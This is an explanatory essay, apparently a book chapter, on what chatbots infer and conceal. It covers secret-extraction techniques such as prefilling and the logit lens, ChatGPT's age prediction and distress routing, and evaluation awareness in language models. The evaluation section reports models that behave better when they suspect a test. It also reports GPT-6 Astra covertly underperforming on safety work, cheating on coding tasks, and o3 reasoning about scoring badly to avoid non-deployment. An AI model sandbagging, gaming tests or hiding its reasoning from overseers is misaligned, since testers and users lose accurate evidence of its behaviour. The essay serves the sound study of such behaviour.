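The researchers then tested ways of getting the secret out. A second, smaller language model played the auditor. It knew that the chatbot had learnt the user's gender in training, received whatever a given technique turned up, and had one guess, so chance was 50 per cent. Some of the techniques need only the ability to send the chatbot text:

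- trick questions, like those the chatbot had learnt to resist;
- prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the reply, such as "My secret is:", and the chatbot completes it;
- having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since it learnt secrecy in its role as an assistant;
- a long series of examples in which an assistant gives its secrets away, followed by a request for this one.

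Other methods need access to the model's activations. The logit lens converts the activations in a middle layer into the words the model would write if it stopped there. The sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into features that people can more easily interpret. Both could find strong signs of "female" while the chatbot was denying that it knew the user's gender, although Cywiński and colleagues say they picked the clearest examples to show.

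Prefilling and writing the user's side worked best across the three kinds of secret in the study, which also included chatbots that hid a word or a coded instruction. Looking inside the model helped the auditor more than simple baselines did, but less than these two methods. This is a little surprising, because a chatbot that acts on a fact must represent it somewhere, and one might expect reading that representation directly to work best. The secrecy apparently depended on the assistant beginning its own replies, and it failed when someone else began them. A chatbot that finishes a sentence also puts the secret into plain words, whereas the logit lens gives the auditor a list of candidate words to interpret.

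The best technique requires writing the start of the chatbot's reply, which people using an ordinary website usually can't do, so it is mainly available to auditors and developers. The experiment shows that a chatbot can use what it has inferred about a person while denying that it knows it, and that an auditor who already knows what kind of secret to look for has ways to find it. An auditor who didn't know there was a secret about gender would have a harder job. Because the researchers deliberately trained the chatbot to be secretive, the experiment doesn't show how often chatbots withhold what they have inferred about people without such training.

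### What an assistant's choices give away

The secret-keeping chatbot still gave advice that suited a woman, and someone who read enough of it could work out why. Assistants increasingly act for their users as well as answering them, by booking rooms or ordering food. The people on the other side of those transactions see the assistant's choices, even if it never describes its user to them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that such choices can reveal what an assistant retains about its user.

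This inference uses the food-truck method, with the assistant in place of the student. Suppose a travel assistant picks an expensive hotel with probability 0.8 if its user model represents the user as well off, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. If a booking site starts with even odds that the model represents the user as well off, one expensive booking raises them to 8:3, a probability of 0.73. Three such bookings raise them to about 19:1, or 0.95, if each is independent evidence. The steering results make it plausible that a user model affects such choices, since the price of the cars and apartments that Llama-2-Chat suggested rose steadily with the setting for high socioeconomic status.

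A careful assistant could reword a message that asks for a low-sugar breakfast, or leave the request out. It has fewer options when choosing a hotel, because it has to pick one. It could pick the same hotel it would pick for anybody, but then the user gets no benefit from having told it anything.

The estimate that the assistant leaks in this way may be wrong. If the assistant has mistaken a frugal user for a rich one, the booking site will come to treat her as rich and may raise its prices. She cannot easily correct the mistake, because she cannot see the assistant's estimate or the one the site has drawn from it.

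## Age and distress inferred by ChatGPT

Since 20 January 2026, OpenAI has used people's activity on ChatGPT to estimate whether they are under 18. Users can see in their account settings whether the company treats them as under 18 or as adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the evidence: how long the account has existed, the hours when the user is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. The estimate can overrule the date of birth given at sign-up, because a child could otherwise get the adult version by entering an earlier year.

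Each of these clues is weak. For example, an account that is quiet during school hours and busy from four o'clock could belong to a pupil or a teacher. OpenAI has not explained how its model combines the clues, but it says the rollout is helping it learn which ones improve accuracy. That suggests a cue-based system, like the program that looked for signs of cancer in search histories.

### What changes for a flagged account

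At first, a flagged account got a filter that reduced gore, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has placed flagged accounts in a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot in this version must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds users more often to take a break. Flagged accounts stay open, and OpenAI says it shows no ads in them.

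If a new estimate moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI tells them by email and through a prompt in ChatGPT. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that they also learn which signals led to the estimate.

To contest the result, an adult has to verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI says it never receives the images, only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account. People can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction, but verification is the only opt-out the help page describes, and it isn't available to every account. Adults who don't want OpenAI to guess their age from their habits may therefore have to give another company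 a selfie or an identity document. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one user who would rather delete their account than send a selfie.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the system scores 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors, and flags those that score above a threshold. If it misclassifies 10 per cent of minors and 10 per cent of adults, it flags 90 of the 100 minors and 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the flagged accounts therefore belong to adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

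OpenAI could move the threshold, but each move reduces one error and increases the other. The numbers in the next table are invented too.

| Threshold | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 270 | 73% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 9 | 13% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 30 more minors but restricts 81 more adults, about three for each additional minor. Lowering it from middle to low finds only 8 more minors and restricts 180 more adults, more than twenty for each additional minor. Missing fewer minors while also restricting fewer adults would take better evidence.

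OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age, which means it uses a low threshold for treating someone as a minor. This is reasonable if the filter takes little away from adults and protects children from something serious. But the company also had a commercial reason to sort its users by age. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* connects the system to OpenAI's plan to give adults some of the content it had previously restricted. If the adult version included erotica, both errors would matter more, since a missed child could see it and a wrongly flagged adult would lose access to it.

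### The figures OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has not published how often the system mistakes minors for adults or adults for minors, the threshold it uses, or the share of accounts it flags. The only figure for either error is second-hand. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. Keegan adds that OpenAI's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the adult mode, which the company later delayed.

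If the 12 per cent means that the system missed 12 of every 100 minors, it is close to the middle row of the table. The figure is of little use without the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors, because a system that flagged everybody would miss no minors. TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in teen mode, but complaints aren't enough to calculate a rate.

Complaints also alert OpenAI to adults it mistook for teenagers more than to teenagers it mistook for adults. An adult in the teen version has a reason to verify her age, which tells the company that it was wrong, but a 14-year-old in the adult version has no reason to report the error.

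In January, OpenAI said that age prediction would reach the European Union "in the coming weeks". The help page now has a rule for Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document, so the system probably operates in at least one EU country. OpenAI gives no results for the EU. When age prediction launched, the US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating how chatbots may harm children, according to *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content*. No regulator appears to have published a finding on the accuracy of age prediction.

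### Thirteen years old, registered as nineteen

For *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media and technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT would detect that a user was a child. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a lift from their parents. ChatGPT did not move any account to the teen version, even after the testers eventually said outright that they were 13.

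*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), an account by a member of the group, quotes a reply that began "At 13" and went on to discuss stages of growing. The chatbot had inferred the user's age and was using it to write its answers, while another part of the service still classed her as an adult. A parent who read the reply might assume that the teen protections were on.

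*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it deliberately requires several signals to predict a user's age and can take up to two weeks to do so. OpenAI said that users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version. The testers saw no sign of this protection. Their seven-day test shows that a child can hint at her age for a week, and eventually state it outright, without being moved out of the adult version, though the system might have identified these accounts later.

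The delay makes sense for the times of day when a user is active, which reveal little until there are many days of data. It is harder to defend when a user directly states their age. Repeatedly claiming to be 13 is much better evidence of age than claiming to be 19, because few adults gain anything by the first and a child has an obvious reason to do the second. Some adults will still write "I'm 13" in a story or a joke, or when asking on behalf of a child. OpenAI could apply the full protections straight away and lift them if later evidence pointed to an adult.

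### A different model for sensitive messages

OpenAI had started acting on signs of distress some months earlier. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company's example of a trigger, "when signs of acute distress are detected", and reports its reason, that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

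By late September, OpenAI was testing a broader trigger for switching models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". A topic is only a clue to the user's state of mind. A novelist writing a funeral scene may send messages similar to those of a man whose wife has just died, and someone in danger may write only about homework.

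Many subscribers who had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, objected when a different model answered. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another user reported that the screen still displayed GPT-4o while GPT-5 was answering.

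Turley replied that the switch applied to single messages, that it was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This only partly answers the charge of secrecy, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. In October, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*, OpenAI began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and repeated that users could ask which model was active. A forum thread from the same month, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, quotes an OpenAI explanation that a "Used GPT-5" note would sometimes appear under a reply. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which ended switching from that model.

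### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many of the company's users showed signs of distress in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

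The user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. One person can appear in more than one row. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion in September 2026. If the shares had stayed the same, about 1.5 million of those users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and searching its traffic for matches. It did not diagnose anyone, and it calls the results an initial analysis that may change significantly. It also says its system produces some false positives, as the cancer screening did.

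False alarms can inflate the estimate. Suppose 500 people in a million are planning suicide, and the system detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, giving an estimate of roughly 0.15 per cent when the true share is 0.05 per cent. The published figure could also be too low, because the search cannot find people who never mention their plans. OpenAI did not publish the detection and false-alarm rates, which would help readers judge how far off the figure might be.

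OpenAI published results showing that, in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Pairs of experts agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was desirable. These percentages describe the quality of the replies, not how often the system recognises that a person is in distress.

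### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can receive alerts about signs of suicide or self-harm and, since August 2026, eating disorders. Common Sense Media tested this on more than a dozen new linked accounts. Testers posing as teenagers said explicitly that they were in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

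OpenAI replied that many of the tests took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. Common Sense Media found that some accounts had been linked for longer, though it doesn't say how many. It received four alerts over weeks of wider testing, and concluded that alerts depend more on a history of such conversations than on how serious any one is. That is plausible, but four alerts are too few to establish it.

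The group also compared the chatbot's replies before and after the teen version launched, using 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to warrant a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, while the share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. OpenAI says that users under 18 received more hotline information in its own, larger dataset. Changes to the underlying model between the two periods may have caused some of the difference.

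Before the launch, nearly every reply to these prompts also contained a question, such as whether the person was feeling faint. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did. Asking is the most direct way to find out how much danger someone is in, and it lets the person correct a wrong guess.

### When to act on a guess

The best argument for acting on these inferences is that some people will not or cannot say that they are underage or unwell. A 13-year-old who has registered as an adult won't volunteer for the teen version, and a person in the middle of a psychotic episode may not recognise that he is ill. Neither would be protected if OpenAI waited for them to ask.

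How much evidence OpenAI needs depends on how it acts on the inference. If it switches models because it wrongly inferred distress, the user gets one reply from a model they did not choose, so weak evidence may be enough. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor must accept restrictions or prove her age, and proving it takes away more of her privacy than the original guess from her hours of activity. Flagging users as minors therefore calls for better evidence, and for published error rates so that outsiders can judge the tradeoff.

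There is little reason to switch models without a visible notice, since the second model can take the same care if the user knows it is there. The "Used GPT-5" note describes the conversation as sensitive without describing the user. This avoids the risk that some people might feel accused by a message saying they seem distressed, and write less openly afterwards.

An alert tells someone else what ChatGPT has inferred, so it can do harm even when the inference is right. One teenager the testers played was a 14-year-old with an abusive father, and one of their messages warned that contacting him would put her in danger. On another linked account, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact parents, even though parental notifications were turned on. A teenager who believed this might reveal things she would otherwise have kept from her father. ChatGPT could give her a hotline number without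 telling anyone at home, but its replies to the prompts about suicide and self-harm included one less often after the launch (77 per cent) than before (88 per cent).

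## Language models that infer they are being tested

A language model can infer why someone wrote its prompt, in particular whether the writer wants help or wants to see how the model behaves. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not its output mentions the test.

Suppose a company asks a model to sort a mailbox, and the third message is a confession of fraud with a password underneath. Real evidence of fraud is rare and usually buried, but a test designer needs the model to find the temptation within a few messages. If 1 in 100 jobs like this is a test, and a confession this easy to find is 200 times as common in tests as in real mailboxes, finding one raises the odds that the job is a test from 1:99 to 200:99, a probability of 0.67.

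OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists some less obvious cues that a model is being tested, including inconsistent replies from the tools it is using, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Tests based on real conversations can contain them too. When OpenAI replays a programming session with a new model, another language model has to simulate the tools, and its mistakes can reveal that the session is artificial.

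### Asking a model to spot the test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, as Needham and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The leading models of the time scored well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026).

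Researchers often use the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real conversations. The curve plots the share of tests the model detects against the share of real conversations it mistakes for tests, at every possible score threshold for calling something a test. The area under it equals the chance that a random test gets a higher score than a random real conversation.

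For example, suppose a model gives three tests the probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real conversations 0.6 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it would still be 0.83 if all five scores lay between 0.90 and 0.99 in the same order, even though the model would then classify every conversation as a test.

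Asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt it to infer that it is, just as asking about a user's gender may prompt a guess. A model that answers "test" may therefore not have considered the possibility while it was doing the task.

### Suspicions that models write down

Reasoning models write out their working, so researchers can have another model search it for remarks about tests. To reduce covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against such behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

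The training also made the models mention tests more often. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed these mentions from their reasoning, and less often when the researchers added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better when they suspected a test, as OpenAI acknowledged.

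Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, traced the remarks to a stage of o3's development before this training, in which the model earned rewards for solving difficult tasks. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of responses in which o3 said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during part of that stage, although the stage included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 had not simply picked up a habit of saying this everywhere.

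Such remarks seem to be rare in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked more broadly for any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task. They confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal programming conversations and 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's turns. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in a later OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, six models mentioned being evaluated in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real programming cases and 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of cases in a test. Hsu and Arnesen had chosen real cases that resembled the test, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier figures.

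Language models from several developers can infer that they are being tested. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report published with the model, that it said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model released that November, did so more than any other recent Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Neo Research found in tests that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise evaluations, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

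### Suspicions found only in the activations

A model can recognise a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 per cent. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Someone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

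Developers therefore also look for awareness in a model's activations. The next table breaks down the turns in one set of behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, using figures from *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

| Sign of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
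| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The activations clearly indicated awareness of being tested in 6.8 per cent of turns, and the model mentioned it in only about one in twenty-three of those. The model stated its awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns, but in nearly three quarters of those the activations did not show it. Either this way of detecting awareness misses many cases, or a model can write about being tested without the internal state the researchers were looking for.

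The newest figures, reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), are for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations reviews each test transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The summary of the April card gives 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, but that figure counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, so it is not directly comparable.

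*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared internal and stated awareness of being tested in six models. In each model, activations in at least one layer separated tests from real use with an AUC above 0.7. Models with a clearer internal distinction also tended to state their awareness more often.

### A model with a visible marker

In all of these studies, nobody knows for certain which prompts the model took for tests, so readings of its activations can't be checked against a known answer. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, to signal when it suspected it was being tested.

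Researchers generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After training on these documents, Qwen did the same, but it also discussed tests and the symbol at length in its reasoning. The researchers then trained it on reasoning edited to remove those discussions. Afterward, it mostly stopped mentioning tests but still printed the symbol.

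The next table shows how often the symbol appeared when the instructions identified the model as one of the fictional company's.

| Prompts | No further hint | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used activation classifiers, a second method that translates activations into words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all three on the original Qwen, which had not learned the symbol. Across four sets of prompts, the best classifier had a median AUC of 0.66, the best version of the translation method 0.72, and the best question-answering model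 0.63. On one of the four sets, none of them did detectably better than chance.

The researchers consider this an easy case, because the model relied on obvious cues and marked its conclusion with a symbol. The result is a reason to treat Anthropic's 43 per cent as an estimate with an unknown error rate, though it doesn't refute that figure, which comes from a different model and procedure.

### A conclusion about someone or a familiar kind of text?

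A program could learn to label exam-like questions, such as those with four lettered answers, as "test" without representing anyone's purpose, much as a spam filter labels emails. The retrained Qwen often behaved this way. Its symbol tended to appear where the original Qwen's output had described a prompt as looking like a test question (a correlation of 0.42), but not where that output had suggested that someone was checking the model's behaviour (−0.09). In one set of puzzles, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97.

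The table also contains evidence against such a simple explanation. When the instructions said that the exam questions were not an evaluation, the symbol almost disappeared, even though the questions still looked like an exam. The model had evidently connected the symbol to the idea of evaluation. But a text classifier could also learn to weight the words "not an evaluation" heavily, so this doesn't show that the model was reasoning about the writer.

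Hsu and Arnesen's study offers better evidence. It tested whether programming models respect warnings. When a model worked out this purpose, it passed 61.3 per cent of the time. When it concluded that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it passed only 22.8 per cent of the time. The models believed they were being tested in both cases, so they seem to have acted on a more specific idea of what the tester wanted. However, the attempts were not randomly assigned to the two guesses, so some prompts may have made both the wrong guess and failure more likely.

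Researchers could separate the two readings by varying a prompt's purpose independently of its style. A pupil pasting in her homework and an examiner testing the model may send the same question. If an earlier message says the pupil has an exam tomorrow, a model that reasons about purpose should stop treating the question as a test of itself. It should also change its other expectations, for example by expecting her to want an explanation. A classifier that is given only the wording, like the one Garg used for user attributes, could show how much of the result can be predicted from the wording alone.

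In some cases, the model may not have reached a settled conclusion about whether it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe o3 using "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, or switching between them. They found it difficult to say whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

### Omission and concealment

A language model can leave out its suspicion that it is being tested because the task doesn't call for it, or because of what would happen if someone read it. Only the second is concealment. Similarly, a driver who slows down for a speed camera without mentioning it is concealing it only if she keeps quiet so that her passenger won't find out.

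The results for Opus 4.6 look more like omission. It rarely brought up the possibility of a test but often acknowledged it when asked, whereas the chatbot trained to hide its user's gender denied knowing it. An experiment with o3 also shows that a model that doesn't mention a test may still know about it. Researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would stop its deployment or, in another version, that scoring below the threshold would. As training went on, o3 reasoned increasingly about the evaluation only in the first version, which gave it a reason to score badly. It had the same information about being tested in both versions, so how much it wrote about the test depended partly on whether the test affected what it should do.

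In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, o3 reasoned about oversight in 54.9 per cent of responses late in the first stage of training, but the released model did so in only 2.7 per cent. Its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learnt to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learnt not to write down its thoughts about oversight. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which.

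OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, a later model. In a coding test, it completed about 10 per cent of the requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when a matching task was presented as capabilities work. In most of the real sessions where researchers had first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams, who says there is no evidence that this was strategic and thinks the model may find the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. Whatever the cause, the model did not explain its weaker work, and this misled the people who relied on it.

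Evidence that a model is concealing its awareness of a test would have to show that its silence depends on whether it expects a reader. Researchers could keep the task the same but tell the model in some runs that nobody will read its reasoning, and in others that a reviewer will. If it recognises the test equally well in both cases but mentions it only when it expects no reader, mere omission would be a poor explanation for its silence. If the model falsely denied recognising the test when asked directly, that would also count, provided that its activations or behaviour independently showed that it had recognised it. An internal sign that the model had decided to withhold its awareness would be stronger evidence than a sign of awareness alone.

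If training penalises remarks about tests, a model may stop making them without intending to hide anything. Researchers would still lose evidence that the model had recognised a test, just as they would if it had concealed this deliberately.

### How awareness weakens a safety test

A safety test uses behaviour under test to estimate behaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it suspects 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real conversations, it misbehaves in about 9.6 per cent of them, more than three times the measured rate.

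A test can also make models look worse than they are. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen tested respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

A developer needs to know how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, as well as how common it is. The main complaint in cheema's essay is that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a programming task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per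 cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it, while the rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57 to 53 per cent). The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and the model may have read the line as a hint to behave well.

To measure how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the activations that represent it in Opus 4.6 and repeated the tests for the model's system card. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean that the model would help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing the activations would have removed a safeguard that works just as well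 in real use.

More realistic tests would help with either problem, but OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models accepts as real may look artificial to the next. Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that models may already notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

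## Machines that hide what they know in fiction: Herbie, Giskard and HAL

Stories about secretive machines are useful as thought experiments because the author decides what the machine knows and which rules it follows, then works out the consequences in the plot. The author can also tell the reader what the machine has recognised and why it kept quiet, which researchers can rarely be certain of with a real language model.

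In Isaac Asimov's short story "Liar!" (1941), a robot called Herbie reads minds and lies to spare people's feelings. Giskard, a robot in Asimov's novels *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) and *Robots and Empire* (1985), hides his ability to read and alter minds. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), keeps the purpose of the voyage from the astronauts.

### Four questions for Herbie

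Herbie, a robot in a story reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), was built with a brain that can read minds, and his makers don't know why. Making such a brain takes 75,234 steps, any of which could have gone wrong. While the staff look for the fault, they also ask Herbie about things that matter to them personally.

| Who asks | What they hope for | What Herbie says | What turns out |
|---|---|---|---|
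| Susan Calvin, robot psychologist | That her colleague Milton Ashe loves her | He does, and the pretty visitor was only his cousin | Ashe is about to marry the visitor |
| Peter Bogert, mathematician | To replace the director, Alfred Lanning | Lanning has resigned and Bogert is next | Lanning denies it |
| Bogert again | That his mathematics is sound | He sees no mistake, and Bogert is the better mathematician | Lanning finds that Herbie is brilliant at it |
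| Lanning | Not to be outdone by a machine | He doesn't know what went wrong in the factory | He later says he does |

Calvin believes Herbie because the robot can see everything Ashe feels. But Herbie would have told her that Ashe loved her whether or not it was true, so his answer gives her no evidence. By Bayes' rule, if she had put the probability at 0.10 before she asked, she should have left it at 0.10.

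When Herbie tells Calvin that he knows which step in the factory went wrong, Bogert finally objects that the claim may not be true, since it is what she wants to hear. Calvin replies that a robot who can read the minds of two mathematicians must know at least as much mathematics as they do. Her argument is reasonable, but the story never confirms it, because Herbie breaks down before he gives the solution.

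Herbie's lies stop working when Bogert and Lanning question him together. Bogert wants to hear that Lanning has resigned, and Lanning wants to hear that he hasn't. Herbie can't please both, so he says nothing.

### How Calvin breaks him

Calvin then uses the First Law of Robotics against him. Asimov worked out his three Laws in 1940 with his editor John W. Campbell, according to the information-systems scholar Roger Clarke, and in the stories robots have them built into their brains. Her argument needs six premises, some of which she leaves unspoken:

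1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
2. Hurt feelings are harm.
3. If Herbie tells Lanning and Bogert what went wrong in the factory, he will hurt them, because a machine will have solved what they could not.
4. If he doesn't tell them, he will also hurt them, because they want the solution and know he has it.
5. He must either tell them or not tell them.
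6. He may not cause a small harm to avoid a larger one.

Whatever Herbie does, he breaks the law. Calvin repeats the two halves of the dilemma in turn until he screams and collapses. She says that he isn't dead, "merely insane".

The fourth premise became true only when Calvin got Herbie to admit, in front of Lanning and Bogert, that he knew the answer. Until then, his lies had prevented the dilemma. Lanning had believed that Herbie didn't know the answer, and Bogert had believed that Herbie was bad at mathematics, so neither felt that he was keeping anything from them. Once he admitted that he knew, his silence became hurtful.

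The men try to get round the fifth premise, which looks like plain logic, by offering to leave the room so that Herbie can tell Calvin alone. Herbie answers that they would still know the solution came from him. He might have avoided the trap by refusing, from his first day, to discuss what he read in anyone's mind. He would have had to refuse every such question, because if he were silent only when the truth hurt, his silence would reveal it.

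A designer could reject the second premise and count only bodily injury as harm. Herbie would then have no reason to lie, but he would also have no reason to be discreet. When Calvin asks whether he has told anyone that she loves Ashe, he says he hasn't because nobody has asked. A robot redesigned this way would tell the first person who did. After Ashe announces his wedding, Herbie tries to convince Calvin that she is dreaming, and she accuses him of trying to drive her mad. Most people would call that harm, but a designer who ignored feelings would have to ignore it too.

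The sixth premise is the best one to give up. Suppose the truth about Ashe would hurt Calvin by 3 on some scale, and finding out Herbie had lied would hurt her by 10. The lie does less harm on average only if the chance she finds out is below 0.3. Ashe works in the same building and is planning a wedding, so the chance is close to 1. A robot that cared as much about her feelings as Herbie did, but could weigh harms against each other and look a few weeks ahead, would have told her the truth or declined to answer. It could also have told Lanning and Bogert the solution, reasoning that their pride would recover.

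Somebody has to decide how to weigh one harm against another, though, and a robot that may do a small harm to prevent a larger one can also persuade itself to do a great deal of harm. Asimov's later novels are about such a robot.

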